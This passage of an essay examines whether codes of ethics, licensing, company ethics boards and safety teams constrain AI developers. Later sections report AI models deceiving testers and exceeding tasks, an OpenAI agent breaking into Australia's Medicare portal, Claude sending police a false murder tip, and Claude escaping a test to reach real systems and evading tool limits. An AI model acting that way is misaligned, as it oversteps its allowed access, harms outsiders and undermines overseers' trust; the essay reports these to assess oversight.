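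They collected dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum, added some from an earlier study of business students, and tested 21 on a small group of graduate students. They kept 11 vignettes. Among the forum dilemmas, they favoured those that had divided the graduate students, because people don't need a code to answer easy questions. Two of the vignettes resembled real scandals. In one, modelled on the Volkswagen affair, a developer could write software that makes a car pass emissions tests it would otherwise fail.

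McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each vignette, participants then chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

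The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. On the emissions vignette, the professionals answered as follows.

| Answer | Shown the code (49 people) | Not shown the code (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the cheating software | 21 (43%) | 21 (38%) |
| Unsure | 1 (2%) | 3 (5%) |
| Don't write it | 27 (55%) | 32 (57%) |

(The published results label the two actions only A and B, but A must be writing the software. Forty-seven students chose B. Nineteen of the 63 students recognised the Volkswagen scandal and none of those agreed to cheat, so at most 44 could have.)

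The people who saw the code were slightly more willing to cheat, but the difference is probably due to chance. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 13 percentage points less cheating to 24 points more, so the results would also fit a code that reduced cheating by a quarter, from 38% to 28%.

The experiment had other limits, some of which McNamara and colleagues point out. Participants said what they would do, with no boss or deadline, and they saw the code only briefly. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a particular code with a general statement rather than with no statement at all. Several earlier experiments in other occupations found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect. McNamara and colleagues give good reason to doubt that handing developers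 a code greatly changes their decisions, but they did not test the effect of working under one for years.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than seeing the code of ethics. All 19 students who recognised the scandal declined to write the software, while 12 of the other 44 agreed. The study didn't control who knew about the scandal, so those who did may have paid more attention to ethics, or remembered that it had cost the company $30 billion. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers how their choices resemble notorious cases might help them decide better, and that would be easy to try.

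Software engineers at Volkswagen recognised that the cheating devices were wrong and objected to management, but they did not go to the authorities. A better code of ethics would not have helped them much unless it had also made it safer to report their employer.

### An exam that seems to have reduced misconduct

The best evidence that ethics training can work comes from finance. Many Americans who want to sell investment advice take an exam called the Series 66. Until 2010, 80% of its questions covered rules and ethics and 20% covered technical material, such as the theory of capital markets. Then, after calls for more technical training, the split became 50/50. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change to test whether studying more ethics affected how advisers behaved.

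Kowaleski and colleagues used records of nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives from 2007 to 2017. They compared people with similar experience who worked for the same firm in the same city in the same year, some of whom had passed the exam before it changed and others after. Those who had passed the older exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. For example, if 8 in 1,000 people who passed the newer exam committed misconduct in a year, only 6 in 1,000 who passed the older one would. Misconduct ranged from failing to warn a customer about a risk to forging signatures and theft.

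This is stronger evidence than the ACM experiment because it concerns what people did, sometimes years after the exam, when they had real money to gain. The sample is also large enough to reveal a modest effect. Comparing advisers at the same employer rules out the possibility that those with more ethics training had joined firms with less misconduct. However, Kowaleski and colleagues could not assign advisers to exams at random. Advisers who qualified before 2010, for example, were at a different stage of their careers during the financial crisis than those who qualified later, and statistical adjustment cannot remove every such difference.

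In 2016 it emerged that Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had opened millions of fake accounts to meet its sales targets. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught*, reports that the bank's advisers who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave after the news broke. Across the industry, departures of such advisers in one year also predicted scandals at the same firm in the next, perhaps because the advisers had seen something wrong before the public did. The older exam might have taught advisers how to avoid getting caught, but that would not explain these departures.

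The exam affected the least experienced advisers most and had little or no effect on those who already had misconduct on their records. *Can ethics be taught?* (Roddel, 2019) describes the exam's role as priming: people who learn early what is acceptable are readier to act on it later. If this is right, an ethics course for senior engineers would achieve less than one for new recruits.

Much of the "ethics" in the exam was also concrete. Candidates had to know how advisers may be paid, when they may hold a client's money and what they must disclose. They also had to understand their fiduciary duty to put the client's interests before their own. They then worked in an industry where regulators punish violations and anyone can look up an adviser's record in a public database. Kowaleski and colleagues did not test whether the same exam would have worked without this enforcement and these public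 records.

### What computer science students take from ethics courses

Universities increasingly teach ethics inside technical courses, so that students meet ethical problems alongside the engineering that creates them. Most evaluations of this teaching measure students' attitudes. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. After a trial at Harvard, 85% of students said that a guest lecture on ethics had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered. In studies by Diane Horton and colleagues, first-year students reported more interest in ethics, and more confidence in dealing with it, after a single module. Additional modules in the same semester did not raise their confidence further. Their scores fell between semesters and recovered when they took another module, which suggests that students need reminders.

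*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports that students who had taken computing ethics courses scored higher on a measure of personal effectiveness, but also on techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems. The survey compared students at one point in time, so it can't show that the courses caused either difference. But if they did, a course could leave some engineers more confident that they can solve an ethical problem by building something.

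Abdalla and colleagues wanted to see what students did when acting ethically required a sacrifice. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All the respondents came from institutions that taught some AI ethics. They listed the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them in a job. Later they said how much they would mind if their work served military purposes, invaded people's privacy or did certain other kinds of harm. The researchers asked about conflicts between these objections and the respondents' applications, such as when someone who strongly objected to military work had applied to Amazon, which has military contracts.

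Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Those who had applied to companies they objected to often said that they needed the money or that every employer had ethical problems. One would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. The sample was small and had no comparison group of students who had not taken an ethics course, so the study doesn't rule out that such courses have an effect. A student could also join a flawed company to improve it. But students who already set their objections aside to get a job may find it harder to stand by them once they have a salary and shares to lose.

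Researchers still know little about whether such teaching changes later conduct. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) argues for adding ethics to courses on the theory of computation, but says no known study has tested whether this improves students' ethical reasoning in later technical courses. Computing has no equivalent of the advisers' misconduct database, so the finance study would be hard to repeat with AI developers.

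### Having a code and enforcing it

Enforcement may explain the difference between the ACM experiment and the adviser study. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of research on how a person's character, the nature of the issue and the organisation are related to unethical decisions at work. Having a code of conduct made no detectable difference to people's choices, but people made fewer unethical choices where organisations enforced their codes.

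Another meta-analysis, Schell-Busey's *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), found that codes themselves improved decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. Both analyses favour enforcement, but they differ on how much a code achieves without it. The finding on enforcement also needs some caution because, according to *Good apples in good barrels*, it rests on a limited number of studies. That paper argues that conscientious people respond more than others to enforcement, so punishment may not work best on the people with the fewest scruples.

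A code of ethics can have little effect when the people in charge do not want to follow it. Schell-Busey recounts that Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had a code, but its directors waived parts of it so that the chief financial officer could profit from deals involving the company. After the collapse, Congress required public companies to disclose such waivers for senior managers.

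An employer's habits also affect how people work, even when their training stays the same. Pierce and Snyder studied more than three million vehicle emissions tests and found that when inspectors moved between firms, their pass rates changed to match those of their new colleagues. The effect was strongest at large facilities and corporate chains. Since the same person was stricter at one firm than at another, individual character and training can't explain the difference. An AI engineer with excellent training might similarly become more tolerant of risk after joining a company where everyone else is.

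### What doctors have and AI developers lack

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many chose principles close to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warns against expecting these principles to work as well for AI as they do in medicine, arguing that medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

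1. **A common aim and a duty to the person served.** Doctors disagree about treatment, but they share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to the patient. AI developers work for companies whose main duty is to their shareholders, and they have no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first.
2. **A professional history with detailed norms.** The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and doctors have revised their standards since, often after terrible failures. Its current code gives detailed opinions on particular practices. The codes of the ACM and of the IEEE, the other big professional body in computing, are short and theoretical by comparison.
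3. **Tested methods for putting principles into practice.** A doctor facing a hard case can turn to hospital policies, precedents and ethics committees. A developer who has promised to make a system "fair" still has to decide what fairness requires, and reasonable people will give incompatible answers.
4. **Ways to hold people to account.** A doctor who behaves badly enough can lose the right to practise. The ACM and the IEEE can expel a member, who can go on writing software as before.

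Even if Mittelstadt is right about medicine, civil engineering may be a better comparison for AI development. Civil engineers don't have patients either. Their clients pay them, and the people who drive over their bridges are strangers, yet engineering codes put public safety first and states license the engineers who certify the plans. A profession can therefore have duties to outsiders without treating them as patients or clients. But bridge engineers agree fairly well on what counts as a safe bridge, and AI developers have no such agreement about safe models. That kind of agreement is closer to what Mittelstadt means by tested methods.

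His other worry, that an AI system's failures are often impossible to trace to one decision, is harder to answer. A large system is the work of many people, none of whom fully understands it or can predict everything it will do. When a surgeon operates on the wrong knee, it is clear who broke a professional duty. If a chatbot harms a few of its millions of users, the cause may lie in the training data, the reward for pleasing answers, a weak test or a rushed launch, and a different team may have handled each. Mittelstadt adds that developers may never learn of the effects, and that people behave worse when they are far from their victims.

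Principles still give people a shared vocabulary for raising objections, and they offer a starting point, which medicine needed too. Mittelstadt objects that companies can cite agreement on principles as a reason to delay regulation, even though the agreement lasts only until someone has to apply the principles.

### What a licence would add

The easiest way to make AI development more like medicine would be to introduce an oath. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Dana Suskind (2025) proposes one named after Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who has warned that AI could escape human control. Engineers would promise, among other things, not to create tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse. Taken literally, this would forbid publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can take them back afterwards.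 Some engineers would welcome that, but others consider open models a public good. Suskind names no organisation to decide what the promise means and no penalty for breaking it.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, makes the fullest case for licensing AI engineers. She blames harmful AI on engineers who lack the skill to improve it or are ordered not to. Under her proposal, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. To get a licence, they would have to complete standardised training and demonstrate competence. They would then have to follow technical and ethical standards set by the profession, and could lose their livelihood if they fell below them.

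Software engineering has little of this today.

| Part of a licence | Doctors | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry exam | Must pass before practising | Usually none |
| Duty to others | A legal duty to put the patient first | Professional codes ask it of members; the employer may want something else |
| Power to strike off | A licensing body can end a career | The ACM and IEEE can end a membership |

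Sharma's main example of failure is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced in 2020 to help hospitals diagnose or treat COVID-19, some within four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested them, and one review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use. An entry exam could plausibly have helped here, because any competent examiner would have failed someone who made those errors. Sharma thinks the threat of a malpractice case would also have made engineers hesitate to sell unfinished tools to desperate hospitals.

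A licence could make it easier for engineers to refuse orders they know are wrong. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) argues that a developer who turns down unethical work loses the job to someone else, and the work goes ahead. If every developer had to follow the same code, the employer would gain nothing by looking for a replacement. Suppose ten people could take over a project, and each has an independent 30% chance of agreeing to do it. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so the first engineer's refusal would rarely stop the work. If fear of losing their licence cut each person's probability to 2%, the chance would fall to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a rule that binds everyone can stop work that one engineer's refusal probably wouldn't. The chance would rise again if even a few unlicensed people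 were free to do the work.

Experience with licensing software engineers is discouraging. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license them. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) recounts that the scheme was unpopular with practitioners, had broad exemptions and was rarely enforced, and that other states showed limited interest. The ACM opposed licensing as "premature" and doubted that it would make software more reliable. As a professional body, it might be expected to resist rules that burden its members, but its objection could still be right. The Texas scheme shows that a weak licence fails, but it is less informative about a strict one, which the state never really tried.

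A more basic dispute is whether AI engineering has agreed standards for a licensing exam to test. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts can yet hold AI engineers to a professional standard, because the field is new and its experts don't agree on one. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi recommends strict liability for now, under which whoever is responsible for the AI pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Later, courts could apply a malpractice standard to matters that require expert discretion, and the ordinary test of reasonable care where experts have come to agree. Sharma replies that the lack of agreement is the very reason to create a profession, which could push its members to develop standards.

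Both are partly right, because AI development raises different kinds of question. Examiners could already test whether a candidate knows how to keep test data out of training data, protect personal information or report a security flaw. But without agreed standards, they could not mark an answer on whether GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate was good enough for release. A licence could therefore remove some incompetent work fairly soon, but it would give little assurance about the judgements that matter most at a frontier company. Strict liability does not need agreed standards, but preventing a catastrophe is much better than compensating people afterwards.

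Licensing also raises practical difficulties. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) was unsure that it was feasible at the time. One of his readers pointed out that local bodies can govern doctors and lawyers partly because they are spread across the country and deal with the public, while AI designers cluster in a few places and often work in secret. In a field that small, the people judging an engineer's conduct might also be former colleagues or competitors. Professions can also use entry rules to keep rivals out, a risk Sharma discusses in her proposal. Most of the people who decide to release a frontier model are executives, whom a licence for engineers would not cover.

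A law could deal with that last problem by borrowing from construction, where a licensed engineer certifies the plans for a bridge. It could forbid a company to release a powerful model until a named, licensed person had certified that the safety work met the standard. The chief executive could still cancel a release but could not approve one alone. The company would presumably look for someone willing to sign without checking carefully, so the arrangement would depend on whether the licensing body punished people who did that.

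### When professional ethics has force

Professional ethics appears to change conduct when people learn fairly specific rules early in their careers, when someone notices and punishes violations, and when refusing an order does not mean losing a career without achieving anything. Investment advisers had the first two, at least in part, and a quarter less misconduct is a worthwhile gain, but three-quarters of the misconduct remained. Financial regulators can tolerate this because one adviser's fraud rarely harms anyone beyond that adviser's clients. A similar improvement among people who decide whether to release a dangerous model would still leave a great deal of risk.

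An AI company could write specific rules and train its recruits without anyone's permission. Credible enforcement would be harder, because the managers who punish violations are often the ones who want the product released, and they can change the rules, as Enron's directors did. Protecting people who refuse is harder still for a company on its own, since its promise not to dismiss them lasts only as long as management wants to keep it. A professional body with power over the whole field could offer both, if its members did not protect one another at the public's expense.

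## What have AI companies' own ethics boards, safety teams and promises achieved?

A developer who objects to a product needs someone to hear the objection and, sometimes, to stop the launch. AI companies have set up ethics boards, review committees and safety teams that could do this, and they have promised governments that they will test their systems and guard against their dangers. With a few partial exceptions, these bodies are forms of internal review, and their powers differ greatly even though their names are often similar.

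### What reviewers can see and stop

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write in *How to design an AI ethics board* that such a board could advise the company's directors, review releases, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or take reports from whistleblowers. How well it does these jobs depends on who appoints it, what information it can see, whether it can stop a release and whether it can speak in public.

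| Form of review | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it stop a release? | Can it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council of outsiders | The company | What managers bring to it | No | Sometimes, and members can resign in public |
| Review committee of senior staff | Management | Projects before launch | While management respects its veto | Rarely |
| Safety team | Management | Test results and logs | If company policy says so, though managers may overrule it | With the company's approval |
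| Committee of the board of directors | The directors | Mostly what managers report | If its charter says so | Rarely |
| Trust that appoints directors | The company at first, then the trustees | What the company tells it | Only through the directors it picks | If its terms allow |

Senior managers can disband an internal board, and members who argue against a launch may harm their careers. Schuett and colleagues think a company can hardly make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A company can sign a contract with an external board, but if it ignored a decision, the worst legal result would be liability for breaking the contract. When they wrote, the only ethics board with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company contracts with the board's members. They can overrule Meta about content on Facebook and Instagram,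 but not about whether to release an AI model. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to give up even this much control.

A weak board could also do harm. Other teams may examine a risk less carefully if they assume the board has already examined it. That would be dangerous if the board had time only for a quick look.

### Two boards that could only advise

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders, chosen by the company, to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter. Google closed the council a week after announcing it, before it had met, and never revived it.

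The council never gave any advice, so its failure is evidence only about how its members were appointed. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company should have a committee with enough time and knowledge choose the first members, and then let the board choose their successors. That might have prevented the petition against Google's council, but Google could still have closed the council after its first unwelcome report.

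The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed to hold off. In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Texas, Axon announced plans for drones with Tasers that could be stationed in schools. It had not consulted the board about these plans. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon put the project on hold.

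Resigning in public was the strongest power Axon's board had, but the board could use it only once. The resignations seem to have worked, though the drones had many other critics. Axon's new advisory council had a narrower job, which Schuett and colleagues describe as giving feedback on a limited number of products. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The technology had improved since 2019, so Axon may have had good reasons to change its mind, but the people who had advised against it were no longer there to assess those reasons.

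### DeepMind's committee and AlphaFold

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave its reviewers a more direct role in decisions. Its Institutional Review Committee, made up of senior staff, oversaw the company's human rights policy and helped decide how to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Accurate predictions could speed up drug discovery, but DeepMind had to consider whether they might help someone design a biological weapon. It consulted more than 30 outside specialists before publishing the code and a free database of predictions in 2021.

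This is how internal review should work. The reviewers saw the system before release, sought expertise the company lacked, and considered how to publish it as well as whether to. However, the decision was also good for DeepMind's reputation, and the company had little revenue to lose by giving the predictions away. The case shows that a committee can improve a release its company wants, but not that the committee could have prevented one.

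At Google DeepMind, as the laboratory has been called since 2023, a Responsibility and Safety Council now reviews projects against Google's AI principles. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of researchers and advocates grades AI companies, could not establish which internal body can halt a release without executives' agreement. It recommends that Google DeepMind clarify this and appoint an executive risk officer.

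### OpenAI's directors and safety teams

OpenAI's directors once had more formal power than any ethics board. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors could not vote them out. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

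The evidence does not establish that a safety board lost to commercial interests, though people often describe the episode that way. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. The new board had an interest in that conclusion, but the old board had not publicly named a dangerous product either. The episode does show that directors may be unable to use a formal power if staff and investors refuse to go along with it. The old board gave them little reason to cooperate because it explained so little about its decision.

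The directors also seem to have known less than their position suggests. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, which would mean it had no chance to stop the launch.

OpenAI's safety teams had better access to the work, but their positions were less secure. In July 2023 the company created a team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. Both of its leaders left in May 2024 and the company dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October OpenAI closed a team that studied whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left and is now the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for outside checks. OpenAI disbanded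 its mission alignment team in February 2026.

A company can close a team without ending its work. OpenAI moved many of these researchers to other groups, where they may have had more influence on products. But a promise of resources to a team means little if the company can dissolve the team ten months later. At the time, these decisions did OpenAI no obvious harm beyond the departures and some bad publicity.

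At the end of 2026, OpenAI's main internal reviewers are its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses models under the Preparedness Framework, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's directors. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the advisory group. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, obtained commitments that the directors' committee could halt a release. The committee's authority is more secure than the advisory group's because management could not remove it without answering to both states, though the committee's members are still OpenAI's own directors.

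### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to avoid depending on its shareholders' goodwill. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, and trustees choose their own successors. Directors picked by the trustees have made up a growing share of the board, and became a majority in April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

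A majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so the trust has more potential power than any advisory council. But it cannot stop a release itself. It has to choose directors who would, and rely on them to notice the danger in time. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That makes it easier to correct a trust that behaves foolishly, but it also lets investors weaken the trust in a dispute that matters enough to them.

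The trust has not publicly blocked anything, which could mean that it is weak or that Anthropic has never needed blocking. The fate of the company's pause commitment is slightly more informative. Anthropic's policy required its directors to approve changes after consulting the trust, yet the company dropped the commitment in February 2026, shortly before the trust's appointees became a majority. The trustees may have thought this was right, but if so, outsiders who had relied on the trust to protect the commitment had misunderstood the trust's purpose. People who want to know whether a promise will hold still have to guess what the trustees will decide.

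### The model that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that internal review can bind a frontier company. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Tests found that it deceived people and went beyond its task. These faults matter most when a model works unsupervised, so they affected the ability OpenAI wanted to sell.

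OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, as Ray reported. According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. No law required OpenAI to run those tests to that standard or to cancel the launch when the model failed them.

OpenAI lost relatively little by cancelling the model. It had released two others, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It was also under unusual pressure, because Australians were angry that same week about an OpenAI agent that had broken into a government health system, and another badly behaved model could have been very damaging. The decision was still sensible, but these circumstances make it harder to tell how OpenAI would act if cancelling a model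 meant losing a year to a rival and nobody was watching.

It is also unclear from this case whether a safety team can stop a launch that managers want. OpenAI's managers may have wanted to cancel the model as soon as they saw the results, in which case the tests gave them good information but nobody had to overrule them. A safety team faces a harder test when the chief executive still wants to launch after reading its report, but such a dispute would probably stay private unless someone leaked it.

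OpenAI also restricted its own work that summer, before it had a product to release. Besides the two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in, it told Axios in August that it was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September it had added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it, and was monitoring everything such models did, including their written reasoning. Testing models at that stage matters because they can do damage before release, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

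### How long outsiders waited to hear

In several of those incidents, companies' AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) entered or misused other people's systems, and the people affected did not find out for months.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside organisation's systems | January 2026 | After Anthropic found it in August |
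| An OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to June and OpenAI's disclosure to September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts to describe delays and worries in Canberra too. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised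 to Australian parliamentarians in October and described new internal measures. The Australian government did not consider the apology enough and now plans to make reporting of AI breaches compulsory, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

The Philadelphia case began with a routine exercise in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a tip through its form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached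 an investigator.

The tip did no harm because a spam filter happened to catch it, not because of anything Anthropic did. If a detective had received it, 81 days would have been enough time to waste a lot of work on it or upset a family.

A company may take months to disclose an incident because it does not know about it or because it knows and does not tell anyone, and these call for different remedies. In the January case, Anthropic had not noticed the incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them.

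Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (roughly 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This large, expensive search makes an undiscovered fifth incident less likely. But the version of Claude that reviewed the transcripts might share blind spots with the versions it was judging, and the scan could miss an incident that left none of the signs it looked for.

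All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. A safety team that examined only the model would have missed that mistake. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

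The companies deserve credit for disclosing much of what is known. Without such disclosure, Philadelphia's police would almost certainly never have discovered where their spam came from. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also described cases where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

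Still, Anthropic decided what counted as an incident, how much detail to give and when to give it. It withheld the names of most of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it also stops readers from asking those organisations what happened. Anthropic's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" may well be right, but the people best placed to confirm it are those whose websites Claude used, and they learned of the cases from Anthropic.

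### How well companies keep their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 companies had done to meet the commitments.

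They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Then they searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, about three-quarters. The whole team discussed the rest.

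The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had signed last, got 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them got nothing for that, and the average was 17%. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports cannot average more than 17%.)

One indicator covered the companies' commitment to internal review, which they had described as "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues gave the point if a company named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point, which meant the two highest scorers, OpenAI and Anthropic, missed it. Inflection's point is weak evidence that its team was still strong, because it was based on documents and the company had lost its chief executive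 and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off.

Some of the other points are equally hard to interpret. The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either and received full marks by default. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies would do anyway to sell their products. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

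The scores may also be too low. The companies had promised to do these things but, apart from the commitment on public reporting, had not promised to publish proof. A company might protect its model weights well and not disclose how, since a detailed description would help thieves. A zero could mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without reporting it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main recommendation is that future commitments require companies to publish evidence that others can verify.

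The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and relies more on judgement. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They worked from public material and a survey, which five companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where a B is worth 3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For governance and accountability, the area closest to internal review, Anthropic got a B and four companies got an F.

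The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause if their models approached certain dangers, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute also noted that Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but was enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from disparaging it. An employee thinking of reporting a danger would probably pay more attention to the enforcement than to the policy.

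The grades depend partly on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Reviewers could decide how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much they disagreed. Mistral, which lets customers download and adapt its models, objected that the index penalises this approach. It said that letting a few companies privately decide what is safe for everyone else is also a risk. Mistral had not answered the survey, but its objection does not depend on that.

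Neither study can show whether a promise changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, or the companies that joined may already have been larger, more careful or better at writing documents. A company can also do more than it promised. OpenAI had weakened its pledge to pause by June, but it still cancelled a model in September.

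Public records are least informative about what a company has not noticed. The index, which counted evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked Anthropic first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already broken into another organisation's systems by then, but the reviewers could not have considered this because Anthropic did not find out until August.

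## What happened when medicine left ethics to its own experts?

AI companies have been reviewing their own ethical decisions for about a decade. Doctors did so for much longer, and they had the shared aims and long professional history that Mittelstadt finds missing in AI. Until the 1960s, no American statute specifically regulated experiments on people. A doctor who wanted to experiment on patients was mostly free to decide whether it was right.

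### Beecher's 22 experiments

In June 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He described 22 experiments in which researchers had risked their subjects' health or lives, often without telling them of the danger or asking permission. The historian David Rothman (1991) recounts several of them in *Strangers at the Bedside*. In one, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections to study other ways of preventing complications. The men did not know they were in an experiment, and 25 of them developed rheumatic fever, which can damage the heart. In another, doctors injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly, senile patients without telling them the cells were cancerous.

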